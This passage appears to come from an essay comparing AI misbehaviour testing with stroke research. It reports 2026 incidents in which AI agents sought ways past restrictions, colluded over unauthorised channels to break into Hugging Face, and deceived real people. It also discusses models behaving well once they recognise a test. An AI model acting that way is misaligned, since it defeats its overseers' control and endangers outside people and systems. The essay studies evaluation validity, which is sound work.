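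The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, where a model can do more damage than in a chat. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, one language model imitated the tools and another, the judge, tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. With a basic imitation, the simulated session passed as the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, and records of past tool replies. The researchers had tuned the imitation against this same judge, so a different one might do better, although they also kept improving the judge. For the next model, GPT-5.5, they give forecasts for such work but report no check against later use.

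Outsiders can make less accurate forecasts of misbehaviour using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. That is useful for a rough comparison of chat models, but WildChat contains nothing like a coding agent's daily work.

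### The incidents of 2026

Three incidents in 2026 involved AI agents that worked for long periods with real tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The other two incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which the institute deliberately gave agents access to the live internet.

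| | Setting | Had earlier tests shown the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited use inside the company, and at least one internal test | OpenAI's existing tests had missed it |
| Hugging Face break-in | A test that reached real systems | Partly, in earlier training |
| AISI's 122 runs | A test that reached real people and systems | Not this clearly |

Only the first involved deployment, and only to OpenAI's own staff. The model sometimes kept looking for ways past its restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is the clearest case of real use revealing a problem that tests had missed, but OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were or how much the model was used. One of the two examples it describes in detail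 came from an internal test, and it is unclear whether the other came from ordinary work.

OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is the AI equivalent of a drug that works in rats and then in patients. The account gives no figures for this claim, which would be important if OpenAI published evidence to support it.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking. The research model was apparently not a model organism.

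There had been earlier signs. OpenAI has said that agents in training had been communicating through unauthorised channels since May, and that agents had gained improper access to one of its internal systems in June. METR did not examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, so its report can't show how well earlier tests would have predicted it.

AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of its test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Some of these actions targeted or deceived real people, though AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind, so these percentages are not reliable rates even for this test.

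These results are even weaker evidence about behaviour in deployment. AISI had switched off filters that normally block hacking, and it reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet. AISI had not seen such behaviour this clearly before, but it is rechecking old tests in case it missed something.

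These two incidents are also relevant to Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about scenarios in which the bad action is the obvious way to reach the goal. A similar situation arose by accident in the hacking exercises that OpenAI used, where perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the permitted way. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks presumably turn up in ordinary work too, so a scenario with no acceptable solution is less artificial than it sounds. But such tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents went beyond their limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

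### Where the comparison with stroke holds

None of these AI studies compares its tests with STAIR's recommendations. The comparison is an analogy, and nobody has tested whether lessons from stroke research improve AI tests.

The analogy works best for explaining how a convenient setting becomes the usual one. A short simulated conversation takes few resources and needs no access to anyone's files. For a more realistic test, AISI's researchers had to work out how Claude Code operates and imitate its tools and instructions. Even Williams and colleagues, who aimed for realism, worked mostly on single chat replies, the part of real use that was easiest to reproduce. Stroke laboratories make a similar choice when they buy three-month-old rats.

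Misalignment tests, like stroke experiments on young rats, can leave out important conditions when they use a convenient setting. The incidents suggest that a short test of one agent would miss the effects of several conditions, including how long the task is, whether it is possible, and whether other agents are present. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the shared channel soon joined in. The exercise could not have shown this if each agent had worked alone, as OpenAI intended.

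But these incidents don't prove that any of the three conditions changes behaviour, for the same reason that a failed stroke trial doesn't prove that age was to blame. In OpenAI's account, the model and the length of its tasks changed together. METR had no comparison group of agents that never found the channel. A proper experiment would give the same model short or long tasks, possible or impossible, alone or with other agents, inside a sealed environment. Testing all eight combinations 300 times each would take 2,400 runs, slightly fewer than the number of animals in SPAN's first trial.

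### Where it breaks down

AI developers can test the model they plan to release, but testers often change it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and both hacking tests ran without the usual filters. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but it brings back some of the gap between the test subject and the deployed system.

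AI researchers can also check their tests against real use, whereas STAIR's participants had no proven neuroprotectant to check their advice against. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour in real use between one and three weeks after its release. Across three releases they compared 60 forecasts with real rates, while Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues found only 50 phase 3 trials in their whole search. The forecasts are far from independent, since each model accounts for 20 of them, and they mostly cover common and fairly mild misbehaviour. Still, a developer can find out within a month that a test predicts badly, and replace it.

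The answer may not stay true for long, though. A rat's response to a blocked artery is much the same now as it was in 1999, but OpenAI released four versions of GPT-5 within the eight months the study covers. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of live internet access when models were less capable and did not reconsider soon enough. A test that predicted one model's behaviour well therefore needs to be checked again for the next model.

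Stroke experiments can err in either direction too, as SPAN's results in ageing mice suggest, but evaluation awareness, which has no counterpart in rats, makes the direction harder to guess in AI tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real conflicts of some kind, and an invented scenario applies enough extra pressure to triple that to 6%. If the model recognises the test in 80% of runs and always behaves well when it does, the measured rate will be:

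0.2 × 6% = 1.2%

The test understates the danger even though its scenario exaggerates the temptation. If the model recognised the test in only 40% of runs, the measured rate would be 3.6%, and the test would overstate the danger. A more convincing environment might stop the model recognising the test, but the extra pressure would remain, so the measured rate could move further from the true one.

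Making an AI test more realistic can also endanger people outside the laboratory. In stroke research, using an old, hypertensive rat instead of a young one costs more but doesn't carry that risk. When AISI gave agents access to the real internet, the test became more realistic but could also harm strangers. Williams and colleagues simulate the tools because letting an unreleased model act on live systems carries the same risk. Their simulation is most convincing when the new model does roughly what the old one did, because it can then reuse real replies from the earlier session. It has fewer real replies to reuse when a model tries something new, which is how many of the worst failures of 2026 began.
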